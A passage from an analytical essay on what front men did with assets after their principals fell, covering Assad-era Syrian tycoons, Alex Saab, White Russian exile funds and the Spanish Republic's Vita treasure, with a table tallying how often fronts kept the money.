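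A senior Syrian official, also anonymous, disputed the report in New Lines' *Balancing Fairness and Stability in Syria's Political Transition* (2025). He called the $1.5 billion figure "entirely false" and said that no settlement was final. By his account, Succarieh only advised the committee, and settlements would cover financial crimes but not protect against prosecution for anything else.

### What later became official

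Later announcements confirmed that Hamsho and Foz had surrendered assets, though not how much. In January 2026 the National Committee for Combating Illicit Gain, which President Ahmed al-Sharaa had created by decree in May 2025, announced a settlement with Hamsho. Syria Direct's *Sanctioned Syrian tycoon Hamsho eyes a 'new chapter' after financial settlement* (2026) reports that he had already given up his steel plant in the months after Assad fell. The official who spoke to New Lines could therefore have been right that nothing was final in July 2025, even if asset transfers had begun.

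The Syrian news site Enab Baladi, citing unnamed sources close to the committee, reported that Hamsho surrendered assets worth about $800 million. Reuters' figures imply that his whole fortune was roughly that size. He may have given up more in the final settlement, or the two outlets' sources may have counted different things. The official terms would settle this, but according to Al Majalla's *Syria's deals with Assad-era cronies raise unsettling questions*, almost nothing about them is public.

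ICIJ's *Companies once tied to Assad kept winning UN contracts* (2026) reports that a Syrian official announced in 2026 that Foz had transferred 32 companies to the state. They now belong to a sovereign wealth fund that answers directly to the president. In October 2026 The Moscow Times' Russian service summarised a Financial Times investigation of the fund, which controls businesses with more than 40,000 employees. The finance ministry had valued the fund at $50 billion the year before, but that figure includes state property, and the fund does not publish its holdings. Three people who had met the fund's director told the Financial Times that he was Succarieh, whom the official had described as an adviser.

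Neither the committee nor Hamsho has published how much of his businesses belonged to him and how much to Maher al-Assad, so it is hard to know whose assets the successor got. Suppose half were really Maher's. By giving up 80% of everything, Hamsho would have surrendered all of Maher's half and 60% of his own. But if Maher owned nearly all of the businesses, the 20% Hamsho kept was more than his own share had been.

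### What Hamsho got in return

Hamsho, who was abroad when Assad fell, returned in January 2025. Azhari and Dalatey repeatedly saw uniformed gunmen at the entrance to his penthouse in Damascus. In a Facebook post after the settlement, he praised the president's "wise policy" of closing the past chapter.

Other Syrians did not consider the matter closed. Protesters gathered outside the committee's headquarters within days, and the government's own transitional justice commission said the financial settlements were no substitute for prosecution. In August 2026, activists organised a boycott of Hamsho's businesses. The soft-drink company Sinalco said it would not extend the licence of its Syrian partner, which Hamsho owned, according to the party newspaper Kassioun. Protesters went to his house, and a criminal court received a complaint that he had threatened to kill activists.

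Hamsho's settlement may also be open to legal challenge. The consulting firm Karam Shaar pointed out that the decree creating the committee limits its jurisdiction to public officials and state employees, while most of those it has pursued are private businessmen. A later Syrian court or government could conclude that the committee had no power to settle with them. A front in his position may accept this risk because he would otherwise lose the assets immediately.

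### The Group without its manager

Yasar Ibrahim fled as Damascus fell and moved to the United Arab Emirates. His sister Nesreen wrote to associates that the family no longer had any connection to the companies and that the new rulers could "run these companies as they see fit". She may have been giving up the assets, or only acknowledging that someone else now controlled the buildings.

The new rulers could occupy the offices but could not use the money as easily. Three senior managers told the reporters Azhari and Dalatey that only Ibrahim's associate Ahmed Khalil had legal access to The Group's bank accounts. The committee asked Ibrahim and Khalil to surrender 80% of the empire in return for immunity, but the talks faltered. Neither man answered the reporters' questions.

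The committee then bypassed them and dealt with middle managers. A key member of Ibrahim's staff said he had handed over data in exchange for immunity. Another financial officer said the committee had taken over at least half of the empire, including Syriatel, where a company document lists a committee member as a signatory. An employee who knows how a front operates may be more willing to talk than the front himself, because he has little of the fortune to lose. Rolando Gapud played a similar role in the Philippines.

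ICIJ reported in December 2025 that one of Assad's intelligence branches had secretly owned Shorouk, a security firm that earned at least $11 million from UN contracts while he was in power. Shorouk's general manager denied this and said the new government had let the firm continue operating. An innocent manager would deny it, but so would a front who wanted to keep the business, since admitting the connection would have exposed the firm to confiscation. The UN later said that a new company, Defense Safe, had taken over Shorouk after its directors were dismissed. Defense Safe's owners are not publicly known.

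### Fronts abroad

No public evidence shows a front sending money to Assad in Moscow or holding companies on his instructions. This is weak evidence that none does, because such payments would be secret and journalists have found out far more about assets inside Syria than about those abroad.

Ibrahim and Khalil managed the palace's money and are not known to have settled. Ibrahim, at least, lives beyond the committee's reach. They could be staying loyal to Assad, keeping what they have, or holding out for better terms. Reuters' account is consistent with all three and does not establish how much they control outside Syria.

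Makhlouf was also in Moscow by late 2025. He and Kamal Hassan, a former intelligence chief, were each spending millions of dollars from there to recruit fighters for an uprising on the Syrian coast, according to *Assad's exiled spy chief and billionaire cousin plot Syrian uprisings from Russia* (Dalatey and Azhari, 2025). Makhlouf could therefore still raise a great deal of money five years after Assad stripped him of his empire, possibly because he had kept part of what he once held for the family.

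Makhlouf does not seem to be spending his money for Assad. He appears to be trying to lead a remnant of the old regime himself, rather than hold a fortune for one. The two exiles are competing with each other, and Reuters says they aim to regain some of their own lost influence. Makhlouf also has little reason to be loyal to Assad, the cousin who ruined him.

It is unclear how much money other associates moved before the committee could stop them. By 23 January 2025, Syria had ordered a freeze on bank accounts linked to the regime, according to a news report cited by the Omran Center for Strategic Studies. Account holders with a banker's help might have used the more than six weeks after Assad's flight to withdraw their money. In June 2026, in response to public questions about property that had changed hands, the committee said it could investigate and confiscate suspect assets regardless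 of who now owned them, the state news agency SANA reported. East Germany's freeze on party assets worked on the same principle, but Syrian decrees do not bind banks in other jurisdictions, such as Dubai.

### Alex Saab

Alex Saab is a Colombian-born businessman who became Maduro's industry minister. Police in Cape Verde detained him in 2020 on American bribery charges, to which he pleaded not guilty, and he spent more than three years in custody there and then in the United States. Maduro campaigned hard for his return and secured it through a prisoner exchange in December 2023, which few principals could do for an associate imprisoned abroad.

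A month after Maduro's capture, a US law enforcement official told Reuters that American and Venezuelan authorities had jointly arrested Saab in Venezuela (Aaj TV, *Maduro ally Saab arrested in Venezuela, US official says*, 2026). Saab's lawyer called the report "fake news", according to Fox News, and Jorge Rodríguez, a senior Venezuelan official, would neither confirm nor deny it. But in May 2026 Venezuela announced that it had deported Saab to the United States. *Venezuela deports Maduro ally Alex Saab to US* (Mazumdaru, 2026) reports that he had by then fallen out of favour with Maduro's successors.

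The phrase "bag man" suggests someone who moves money for a principal, which does not necessarily make him a front. No report of his arrest and deportation names a company or account that he held for Maduro, so it is unknown whether he kept, returned or gave up anything.

Saab's case does show that the successor may value a front's testimony more than his assets. Maduro is awaiting trial on drug charges in Manhattan, and Saab may have to decide whether to testify against him, according to PBS's *Venezuela deports Maduro ally to U.S. for criminal proceedings* (2026). The simple model omits that a front who has lost control of the money can still bargain with what he knows, and that a principal in an American jail can do little to stop him.

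### Who surrendered, and how quickly

Where the assets were seems to have mattered more than where the front man was. Hamsho was safely abroad in December 2024, but his factories were in Syria, and he came home to negotiate over them. Ibrahim was also abroad, but he had sole control of the bank accounts through Khalil, and he did not accept similar terms.

The reported terms match the model's earlier example, in which a front surrenders assets worth 100 and keeps 20. Accepting such a deal is worthwhile if the successor has more than an 80% chance of taking everything anyway, which was surely true of a smelter outside Damascus.

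Suppose, with invented numbers, that a front has 50 in Syria and 50 abroad, and that the successor has a 90% chance of getting the first half but only a 20% chance of getting the second. If the front refuses to settle, he can expect to keep 5 in Syria and 40 abroad, or 45 in total. He would therefore refuse a demand for 80% of everything, which would leave him with only 20. But if the successor knows only about the half in Syria and demands 80% of that, he can expect to keep 50 by accepting and not disclosing the rest, 10 in Syria and 40 abroad. Hamsho and Foz could have kept undisclosed assets abroad in this way when they settled, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

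Fronts less prominent than the best-known tycoons have been slower to surrender than the model predicts. *Syria's illicit gains committee freezes assets of 3,531 individuals and entities* (Ebrahim, 2026) analyses a leaked list of freezes between October 2025 and late June 2026, which only Ebrahim's outlet, NoonPost, has reported. By the end of that period, the committee had released 21 of 68 companies (31%) and 170 of 3,463 people (5%). The figure for people is less informative because the list includes whole families, even newborns, and relatives may have had nothing to settle.

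ICIJ cites a December 2025 study that found that 17 businessmen under foreign sanctions were still in Syria, many without an announced settlement. Some may have settled secretly. Others may be waiting to see whether the government lasts, or may believe they owe it nothing. Amr Salem, a former trade minister, told Reuters he had refused a deal because he had done nothing wrong.

People abroad have been slower still to come forward. In late December 2025 the committee opened a programme under which anyone with business ties to the old regime could declare their assets and settle. It was meant to last about six months, but in August 2026, twenty months after Assad's fall, the committee extended it to 31 January 2027 after people asked for more time. Dhawa (2026) reports in *Illicit Gain Commission extends voluntary disclosure program through January 2027* that these were mainly people outside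 Syria who had been unable to complete the procedures or decide whether to come forward.

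## Exile funds of the White Russians and the Spanish Republic

Unlike Assad's and Maduro's fronts, who mostly served one man, the people who held money abroad for Russia's anti-Bolshevik Whites after 1920 and for the Spanish Republic after 1939 had served a state. Many kept serving its cause after it fell. Their enemies had won at home but could not easily reach the money, and their own side no longer had police or courts to punish theft. If fronts always kept what they could, these funds should have vanished within a few years.

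The Russian money lasted until the late 1950s, and most of the money in the Spanish prime minister's accounts went to refugees. But the Spanish exiles could not agree on who represented the Republic, so the people holding its money could choose whom to obey.

### Kolchak's gold

Admiral Alexander Kolchak headed the White government in Siberia, which controlled a large part of the Russian Empire's gold reserve. According to the accounts collected in *Russian gold*, the original stock was worth 645 million gold rubles, or about $332 million. About 237 million rubles' worth went to the port of Vladivostok. Kolchak's government paid 68 million of this directly to foreigners and pledged 127 million to Allied lenders. Together these come to about $100 million, a rough upper limit on what the gold can have raised abroad. Kolchak had already spent some of the money on American rifles and machine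 guns when his government collapsed in early 1920.

The Soviet government got most of the gold. About 408 million rubles' worth left Omsk by train in November 1919. Kolchak abandoned the train on the way east, and the Czechoslovak troops guarding it handed the gold to the Soviet authorities about two months later.

Financial agents in London, New York and Tokyo and the Council of Ambassadors held the Whites' money abroad. Russian diplomats had set up the council in November 1917, when they refused to work for the Bolsheviks, and ran it for a year without a government to represent, so they were used to having no principal. According to Mironova (2025), in *Русский заграничный дипломатический корпус в период кризиса Белого движения*, the leaders of the diplomatic service ruled out obeying the Soviet authorities or handing their affairs over to Moscow's envoys as the Whites faced defeat in early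 1920.

In *Kolchak's Gold*, the historian Oleg Budnitskii (2022) traced the proceeds through American, British and Russian archives and found that spending continued until the end of the 1950s. Someone who meant to steal the money would be unlikely to take almost forty years to do it, or to leave records that let a historian reconstruct what happened.

An exile fund can also last because the officials who draw salaries from it have a good reason to spend the rest slowly, which can look like careful stewardship. The long life of the Kolchak funds is evidence against wholesale theft, but it doesn't show how much went to refugees and how much to officials' salaries.

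### An attaché without an embassy

Serge Ughet, the Russian financial attaché in New York, was appointed under the Provisional Government that ruled Russia for most of 1917. He then worked for Kolchak. In September 1919 he wrote to thank the State Department for agreeing to release American-printed banknotes to Kolchak's government. After Kolchak's defeat Ughet represented no government, but Washington still recognised him as the custodian of Russian property.

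One account at the National City Bank, worth about $151,449, was in Ughet's own name. In July 1928 he sued for the money on behalf of "the state of Russia". Coleman, the district judge, described him as the plaintiff's "alleged agent". The suit failed in October 1933, and Ughet appealed three days later, according to the appeal judge, Manton.

Ughet publicly said that an account in his own name belonged to the Russian state, but this is weak evidence of honesty. His authority came entirely from being that state's recognised custodian, so he could not easily have claimed the money as his own. He could win in court only by insisting that he had a principal, whereas Interhandel, IG Farben's former holding company, could win only by denying that it had one.

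Some White officers in the Far East also had gold, but what they did with it is less clear. A Japanese Foreign Ministry brief for parliament describes 63 boxes of Russian gold at the Harbin branch of the Bank of Chosen. A Russian lieutenant general had deposited them in a private capacity, and the bank had lent him money against them. He may have needed the cash for his troops or for himself. If he failed to repay it, the bank could keep the gold.

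### The voyage of the Vita

Juan Negrín, the last wartime prime minister of the Spanish Republic, began moving valuables abroad before the civil war ended. In February 1939, as Franco's army overran Catalonia, lorries carried jewels, gold and securities into France, where the authorities let them pass without inspection. Much of the cargo came from the Caja de Reparaciones, which held confiscated property, and from Madrid's Monte de Piedad, a pawnshop. Negrín meant the valuables to support refugees in Mexico.

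The main account of what followed is Velázquez Hernández's *En torno del asunto del yate Vita* (2014). The Republic had put the yacht Vita in the name of Marino Gamboa, a Philippine-born Basque shipowner with American nationality. He was a front, and Negrín's government still controlled the ship. The Vita left Le Havre at the end of February with 151 packages, which the crew had loaded so hurriedly that nobody made an inventory.

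Even before the yacht crossed the Atlantic, its nominal ownership caused a problem. In *Los lekeitiarras y el viaje del 'Vita'*, San Sebastián describes a plan to replace the crew at Southampton and leave Negrín's men on board. The captain, José Ordorica, refused, saying he took orders only from the shipowner, Gamboa.

The Vita reached Veracruz in late March, but José Puche, who was supposed to receive the cargo for Negrín, had not arrived. The yacht could not dock without passing customs, and newspapers began to speculate about it. Enrique Puente, the head of security on board, suggested asking Indalecio Prieto for help. Prieto was a leading Socialist and Negrín's rival, and Puente was devoted to him.

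Prieto went to Mexico's president, Lázaro Cárdenas, who agreed to let the cargo land if Prieto personally took responsibility for it. The yacht moved to Tampico, a quieter port, where men loaded the packages at night onto a military railway wagon. By 2 April the treasure was in a house in Mexico City.

Prieto does not seem to have planned to take the treasure. He told Puche what he had done and offered him the goods. Puche visited the house, found packages everywhere and suitcases open, and refused to accept responsibility for them. His refusal was understandable, since without an inventory he could not have shown that nothing was missing, but it left the treasure with Prieto, Negrín's rival.

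### Two men who claimed to speak for the Republic

On 7 April Negrín sent a telegram warning that nobody could spend the state's resources without an express order from him or the finance ministry. He claimed to head the Republic's last lawful government, which parliament had approved and defeat in the war had not abolished.

There were reasonable objections to this. Britain and France had recognised Franco in February, and in March a coup by Colonel Segismundo Casado had turned much of the Republican side against Negrín. Mexico had recognised the junta that followed the coup, so by then Cárdenas had apparently stopped treating Negrín as the Republic's representative.

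Prieto had no office that entitled him to the money. According to Velázquez Hernández, he knew he could not justify taking it in his own name, so he looked for an institution he could control that could authorise him. He chose the standing committee of the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, which could claim to be the last surviving body with a democratic mandate.

The committee had endorsed Negrín's government only a few months earlier. On 26 July 1939, it met in Paris, declared that government "non-existent in reality" and created a relief board, the Junta de Auxilio a los Republicanos Españoles (JARE), to manage the assets. Negrín called the meeting illegitimate and continued to run his own relief service, the Servicio de Evacuación de Refugiados Españoles (SERE).

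Each man had a plausible legal argument. But Prieto had already held the treasure for nearly four months when the committee gave him a mandate, and JARE then sent him back to Mexico to lead a three-man delegation. The board in Paris was supposed to supervise this delegation but relied on it for nearly all its money, so Prieto's principal in effect depended on him.

Cárdenas had more influence on the outcome than either legal argument. He liked Prieto, and both men wanted to invest the exiles' money in Mexico. A host government that controls the port can decide which claimant gets the assets without ruling on whose claim is valid.

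### How JARE sold the treasure

Prieto's men walled up the packages in a basement. On 6 December 1939 the delegates had a hole knocked in the wall and began selling. Former owners might have recognised their jewellery and claimed it, so a workshop removed the stones and melted down the metal. The Mexican central bank bought the gold, free of tax. Two Belgian dealers bought most of the diamonds. The invoices were in the name of a Mexican company called Native Arts, because JARE feared that Franco's agents would go to court if its own name appeared.

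According to JARE's account books, it took in about $7.05 million by the end of November 1942, including $140,000 for the yacht. Newspapers had speculated that the cargo was worth more than $400 million. The low figure doesn't show that anyone stole the difference, because those estimates had little basis and JARE sold in a hurry during a war that had disrupted the diamond trade. But without an inventory, nobody can compare what came off the ship with what JARE sold. Velázquez Hernández found no evidence of sales outside the accounts, apart from thefts by one delegate.

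That delegate was Emilio Palomo. In January 1940 Puente told Prieto that he had seen Palomo pocket items from the treasure. Prieto issued a general warning, but the thefts continued until someone caught Palomo in the act. He had taken jewels worth at least 55,900 pesos, and a friend of his had put some of the money into a marzipan business.

The delegation took elaborate precautions. Everyone in the workshop, including the delegates, had to wear a long white smock that buttoned at the back and had no pockets. Anyone who saw a suspicious movement had to report it, and the others would search the suspect. The keys to the safes were kept in a small box with two different locks. Prieto had the key to one lock and another delegate had the key to the other. All three delegates had to be present when the safes were opened or closed.

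The known thefts were less than 0.2% of what JARE earned from the treasure. That is a low rate for a store of loose diamonds, but the figure covers only the period after the delegates opened the wall. For about eight months before that, Puente and two companions had guarded the packages, and nobody knew exactly what was in them.

### Negrín's accounts

The accounts suggest that the exile funds were split more evenly between Negrín and Prieto than in *The Divided Exile*, which describes Prieto as ending up with most of them. Moradiellos calculates in *El doctor Negrín y las cuentas financieras del exilio republicano* that Negrín's government had about £1.66 million to spend up to June 1940, after deducting £518,000 of earlier outgoings. At the 1939 exchange rate he uses, that was about $7.2 million, almost the same as the Vita treasure eventually brought in.

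Negrín's finance minister, Francisco Méndez Aspe, and an accountant, Pedro Pra, recorded how they spent it. By June 1940, when Germany defeated France, they had spent £1.44 million. These were the main items:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refugees in France, through SERE | £718,000 |
| Refugees in Mexico | £328,000 |
| Other refugee aid, including disabled veterans | £99,000 |
| Food and evacuation ships for central Spain | £96,000 |
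| Personal subsidies and loans | £25,000 |
| Parliament and the Basque and Catalan governments | £21,000 |
| Salaries of state officials | £13,000 |

Moradiellos puts the refugees' share at 84%. SERE helped at least 20,000 people leave France for Mexico, Chile and the Dominican Republic. Critics accused it of favouring Negrín's supporters and the communists. Such favouritism would be unfair to other refugees, but it would not amount to keeping the money.

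The leaders paid themselves much more than they paid ordinary exiles. Negrín's allowance was 20,000 francs a month and a minister's was 7,500, while a severely disabled veteran could get as little as 300. An average Paris worker spent about 1,860 francs a month in 1937. Negrín's allowance was generous by comparison, but at about £1,355 a year it was a tiny fraction of the fund.

After the fall of France, Negrín moved to London with little more than £200,000. As the money dwindled, running the exile institutions cost about as much as helping refugees. In April 1945, with some £76,000 left, he ordered £30,000 transferred to his own office for political work. Moradiellos thinks this money very likely went into Negrín's personal account, which his partner, Feli López, controlled. It may all have been spent on politics, but spending from a personal account is much harder to check.

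These figures come from books that Negrín's own staff kept and that he guarded until his death. Moradiellos, his biographer, is broadly sympathetic to him. The books could be incomplete, but inventing so much detail over six years would have been laborious, and refugees did reach America on SERE's ships.

### How the holders chose a master

Other people held Republican assets in 1939 and had to decide which leader to obey:

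| Holder | What he held | Whose side got it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrique Puente | The Vita's cargo | Prieto's |
| Marino Gamboa | The yacht itself | Prieto's |
| Fernando de los Ríos and Gonzalo Zabala | Official accounts in the United States | Prieto's |
| Miles Sherover | Other money and securities in the United States | Negrín's |

Puche tried to show that Gamboa had bought the yacht with the Republic's money. Gamboa's representative in Mexico transferred the yacht to JARE instead, and JARE put it in the name of Ordorica, the captain. De los Ríos, the Republic's ambassador in Washington, had fallen out with Negrín over Casado's coup. Sherover, an American who ran a front company that bought aircraft for the Republic, refused to give Zabala the company's other assets, on orders from Negrín's finance minister.

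Each of these men could say that he was serving the Republic and that the other side had no right to speak for it. Rudolfine Steindling similarly said that her real principal was the Austrian Communist Party, but the Spanish holders did not need to deny that the money had originally been the Republic's.

A small extension of the simple model shows how a split among claimants can stop a front from keeping the assets for himself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the assets is worth 80 to him and keeping his word is worth 50. If the only claimant wants everything back, the front keeps the assets. Now suppose a rival claimant offers to leave him in charge, which is worth 40 to him. If he can tell himself that the rival is the true heir, he also gets most of the satisfaction of keeping his word, say 45. Serving the rival is then worth 85, more than the 80 from keeping the assets.

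A split can therefore make a front less likely to steal the assets outright, but also less likely to obey the original principal. The cause may still benefit, but the front is choosing the master who gives him the best terms, and even he may struggle to tell sincere belief from convenient belief.

Fronts can also be more powerful than the people they hold assets for. The Republic had spent about $2.1 million on 22 Bellanca aircraft and a large stock of engines in the United States. Prieto and Cárdenas arranged to sell them to the Mexican government for one dollar so that they could leave the United States before Franco claimed them. Mexican technicians then began assembling the planes, and the mechanic Prieto had sent could not stop them. One plane ran out of fuel on a test flight and crashed, killing the pilot. Mexican officials also helped choose among buyers, and others in Mexico wanted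 the army to keep the planes.

Mexico intervened again in November 1942, when its government took control of JARE. *Empresas y finanzas del exilio* dates the Mexican administration of the relief funds to 1942–45. Mexico could easily have kept the remaining money, but it handed it to a new Republican government in exile once there was one it could deal with.

### What kept the holders faithful to the cause

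Shared belief was probably the strongest tie. The Russian diplomats had refused to serve the Bolsheviks since 1917, even though serving them might have saved their careers, and many of the Spaniards had risked their lives for the Republic. Even so, according to Mateos, both Prieto and Negrín explored returning assets to Franco in exchange for an amnesty that would let refugees go home. Prieto approached Franco's ambassador in Paris about the Vita's cargo in the summer of 1939. He was willing to give up the treasure for the people it was supposed to help, which suggests that he did not regard it as his own.

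Reputation also mattered, because the exiles lived, worked and did politics among the same few thousand people. Prieto never reported Palomo to the police because he feared a scandal, but the story came out. Palomo lost his place in the delegation and his party expelled him. He had already returned 5,700 pesos, and after leaving Mexico he sent another $4,000 from Havana. The jeweller who had bought the stolen pieces also returned some money. JARE recovered about 34,000 pesos in all, or 61% of the known loss, without going to court.

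The holders also watched each other. Palomo was one of three men in charge of the treasure, and a guard exposed him. In London, Negrín put foreign securities into a trust whose trustees included two Swiss advisers, a British Labour MP and a former Spanish ambassador. Any of them could have objected if another tried to take the securities. The trust also helped protect the securities from Franco's government, since British courts rejected Franco's claim that it was a trick to put money in the hands of Republican leaders. It raised just over £100,000 for refugees. The rivalry between Negrín and Prieto probably provided some of the same oversight, since each side was looking for evidence that the other was stealing.

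### Accounts that nobody could demand

In August 1945 the exiled Cortes met in Mexico City and restored the Republic's institutions. Negrín had hoped to lead the new government, but the exiles chose José Giral, who had taken Palomo's place in the JARE delegation. Giral asked Negrín and Prieto to account for the money they had handled.

Negrín replied that he could not draw up a full balance until Prieto and the others had supplied their figures. Prieto did not give Giral a satisfactory account either. Virgilio Botella, who worked on the matter for Giral, recalled that neither man handed over any state property, though neither denied having it. In 1947 Negrín told the next government's finance minister that a government accounts only to parliament, never to another government. He may have believed this, but it also meant that he did not have to show his books to anyone while Franco ruled Spain.

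JARE's secrecy began as a defence against Franco, who might have used any public statement about the treasure to help him claim it, but it also prevented ordinary exiles from checking what JARE had done. *El exilio puesto a prueba* (Sola Ayape, 2014) describes a dispute that began in 1946, when the Mexican journalist Alfonso Junco publicly questioned Prieto about the Vita's gold. Prieto complained that Junco was trying to act as his judge, but the exiles had no court that could have judged him.

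Shortly before he died in 1956, Negrín authorised the trust to return its remaining shares in CHADE, an electricity company, to the people from whom the Republic had confiscated them. He had also kept the Soviet receipts for about $500 million in gold that the Republic sent to Moscow early in the civil war. After his death the receipts went to Franco, according to TIME's *Spain All Gone*. When Franco tried to recover the gold, Radio Moscow replied that the Republicans had already spent it.

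## How often fronts keep the money

About a quarter of the fronts whose choice is known kept the assets for themselves. The true share could be much lower, because four of the five who kept the assets may have really owned them all along. Fronts more often handed assets to the successor than kept them, and the principal or its remnant rarely got anything back.

### The fronts and what they did

The table covers 25 fronts, or groups of fronts, who had to decide what to do with a known asset after their principal collapsed. The successor's reach is strong if its police and courts had power over the assets, weak if they had almost none, and partial in between. An entry is disputed if the sources disagree about what the front did or whether he was a front for that principal.

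| Principal | Front | Assets | Successor's reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Tigers | Benamis abroad | Unknown | Weak | Keeping, in many cases |
| East German party (SED) | Rudolfine Steindling | €237 million | Partial | Unknown, apart from just under a third surrendered (disputed) |
| SED | Trustees of 61 firms | Part of DM 240 million in loans | Strong | Unknown |
| SED | Trustee of its companies abroad | DM 14.2 million and a company network | Partial | Staying faithful |
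| Soviet party (CPSU) | Anatoly Smirnov | $26 million | Strong | Surrender |
| CPSU | Firms holding party rubles | About 660 million rubles | Partial | Unknown |
| IG Farben | Interhandel | Over $100 million | Strong | Keeping (disputed) |
| Ferdinand Marcos | José Campos | Companies and land | Strong | Surrender |
| Marcos | Roberto Benedicto | A quarter of a telephone company | Strong | Surrender |
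| Marcos | Cesar Zalamea | Newspaper shares | Strong | Surrender |
| Marcos | Ramon Cojuangco's family | Nearly $600 million | Strong | Keeping (disputed) |
| Marcos | Eduardo Cojuangco | 20% of San Miguel | Strong | Keeping (disputed) |
| Marcos | Lucio Tan | Company shares | Strong | Keeping (disputed) |
| Sani Abacha | Abubakar Bagudu | $320–340 million | Partial | Surrender of about half (disputed) |
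| Bashar al-Assad | Mohammad Hamsho | About $800 million | Strong | Surrender (disputed) |
| Assad | Samer Foz | $1–1.25 billion | Strong | Surrender (disputed) |
| Assad | Issam Shammout | An airline and other assets | Strong | Surrender (disputed) |
| Assad | Yasar Ibrahim and Ahmed Khalil | Up to $900 million | Partial | Unknown |
| White Russians | Financial agents and ambassadors | Up to $100 million | Weak | Staying faithful |
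| White Russians | A lieutenant general in Harbin | 63 boxes of gold | Weak | Unknown |
| Spanish Republic | Indalecio Prieto and JARE | $7 million | Weak | Staying faithful (disputed) |
| Spanish Republic | Juan Negrín and his staff | $7.2 million | Weak | Staying faithful |
| Spanish Republic | Marino Gamboa | The yacht Vita | Weak | Staying faithful (disputed) |
| Spanish Republic | Fernando de los Ríos and Gonzalo Zabala | Official accounts in the US | Weak | Staying faithful (disputed) |
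| Spanish Republic | Miles Sherover | Money and securities in the US | Weak | Staying faithful |

Some of these people, such as Smirnov and Negrín, were officials who held money openly for their own side, but they are included because they faced the same choice as a front. Three earlier examples are left out because nobody has named an asset that Alex Saab held for Maduro, Assad was still in power when he stripped Rami Makhlouf of his companies, and the lawyers who held shares for Eduardo Cojuangco had a living client.

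Five of the 25 fronts kept the assets, eight surrendered them, seven stayed faithful to their principals, and what the other five did is unknown. Loss to an intermediary was not the main outcome in any case. Banks lost a great deal of money over Novum, but only after Steindling had taken Novum's money out.

How often fronts keep the assets depends on how one treats the doubtful entries:

| Treatment of doubtful entries | Fronts who kept | Rate |
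|---|---|---|
| The four disputed keepers were owners and drop out, and no unknown front kept anything | 1 of 21 | 5% |
| The disputed keepers were fronts, and no unknown front kept anything | 5 of 25 | 20% |
| The disputed keepers were fronts, and the unknown fronts drop out | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| The disputed keepers and all the unknown fronts kept the assets | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| As above, and Bagudu and Prieto also count as keepers | 12 of 25 | 48% |

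Bagudu kept a trust that later grew to about as much as he had returned, and Prieto took charge of a treasure that Negrín had meant for someone else. By a strict standard, both could count as fronts who kept the money.

A group counts as one front here. If each of the 61 East German firms counted separately, the rate could be anything from 6% to 82%. The Tigers' benamis would probably raise it, but nobody has counted them. Leaving out the officials and party leaders who held money openly (Smirnov, Negrín, Prieto, the Russian agents, and de los Ríos and Zabala) would also raise the rate, to a third, since five of the remaining 15 fronts with a known outcome kept the assets.

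Of the eight entries in the table where the successor's reach was weak, six stayed faithful and only the benamis are known to have kept anything. This is almost the opposite of the simple model's prediction that fronts are more likely to keep assets when the successor's reach is weak. All six faithful fronts had served a political cause in exile, which suggests that belief can keep a front faithful even without a threat. The model does better where the successor's reach was strong. Seven of those twelve fronts surrendered the assets, and the four that kept them all claimed to be the owners.

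### The count by money

Of the 25 entries, 13 have a usable sum. Together they come to about $3.9 billion at rough exchange rates of the time, unadjusted for inflation. The total assumes that Eduardo Cojuangco's San Miguel shares had the same value per share as the larger block that changed hands on paper in 1986, and that Ibrahim and Khalil still control half of Assad's business empire.

| What happened to the money | All cases | Without Syria |
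|---|---|---|
| Surrendered to the successor | 46% | 18% |
| Left with the front under a settlement | 14% | 11% |
| Kept by a front who may have been the owner | 20% | 51% |
| Held or spent faithfully | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 16% | 13% |

If the disputed keepers were all owners, no front in this group is known to have kept money without the successor's consent. The highest estimate is that fronts kept about half, which assumes that the disputed keepers were all fronts, that fronts kept all the money whose fate is unknown, and that settlement shares count as keeping.

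Neither figure is very reliable, because a few entries make up most of the total. The three Syrian entries account for about 60% of the money and rest largely on unnamed sources. Without them, the share kept by possible owners rises from 20% to 51%. Most of the 51% is the Cojuangco family's telephone shares, at their 2006 value. These count as "kept" because the family tried to keep them, though it lost them in court. The count by front is cruder but depends less on any single case.

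### Three different rates

People who say that fronts usually keep the money may mean that the front ends up with something, that he ends up with most of it, or that the principal never gets it back. These outcomes happen at very different rates. The figures below cover all 25 entries and describe what people ended up with rather than what they chose.

| Result | Undisputed cases only | With disputed cases | With unknown cases too |
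|---|---|---|---|
| The front ended up with something | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| The front ended up with most of it | 4% | 12% | 32% |
| The principal, its remnant or its cause got something | 12% | 24% | 44% |

Fronts often end up with something because successors pay them to surrender assets. Benedicto, Hamsho and Bagudu each got a share. Fronts end up with most of the assets much less often. The likely cases are the benamis and the two Filipinos who won in court, Eduardo Cojuangco and Tan.

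The principal does badly even when the front does not steal. The principal's side got something in only six entries, all from the White Russians and the Spanish Republic, and three of those involve people who served Negrín's rival. None of the other 19 fronts is known to have returned anything to the principal or its remnant. For example, the trustee who ran the SED's foreign companies seems to have been faithful, but the German state got most of what he held.

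A few German owners outside the table, such as the former parents of two Swiss insurers, recovered money after 1945. But those parents had survived as companies and had documents to support their claims, so these recoveries were closer to ordinary debt collection than to a front staying loyal after its principal collapsed.

### Money that nobody recovered

Subtracting what a state recovered from what a ruler stole gives far too high a figure for what fronts kept. Some of the missing money may still be with the ruler's family, as in Abacha's case, or in foundations like those Marcos used in Switzerland, which his friends in Manila never controlled. The Soviet party had spent large sums before it fell, and loyal managers lost some of the SED's money by running its companies badly. Some of the missing money may also never have existed, if the original estimate was a guess.

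The known cases are also a skewed sample, because both loyalty and theft can stay hidden. A front who secretly pays a dictator's children looks like any other businessman, and so does one who keeps everything after the only other person who knew about the arrangement has died. Most known cases come from lawsuits, confessions and account books, so they include too many fronts who were caught, who quarrelled with someone powerful, or who worked for organisations that kept good records. Theft probably stays hidden more often than loyalty, because a loyal front has to pass the money to someone who may talk, while a front who steals from a dead principal needs nobody else. The true rate of keeping is therefore probably higher than a quarter, though no one can say by how much.

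### Two Roman heirs

Romans of the late Republic often had to rely on a promise that no court would enforce. The Voconian law limited what wealthy people could leave to women. A man who wanted his daughter to have more could make a friend his heir and ask him to pass the estate on. The friend then owned the estate outright and could legally keep it.

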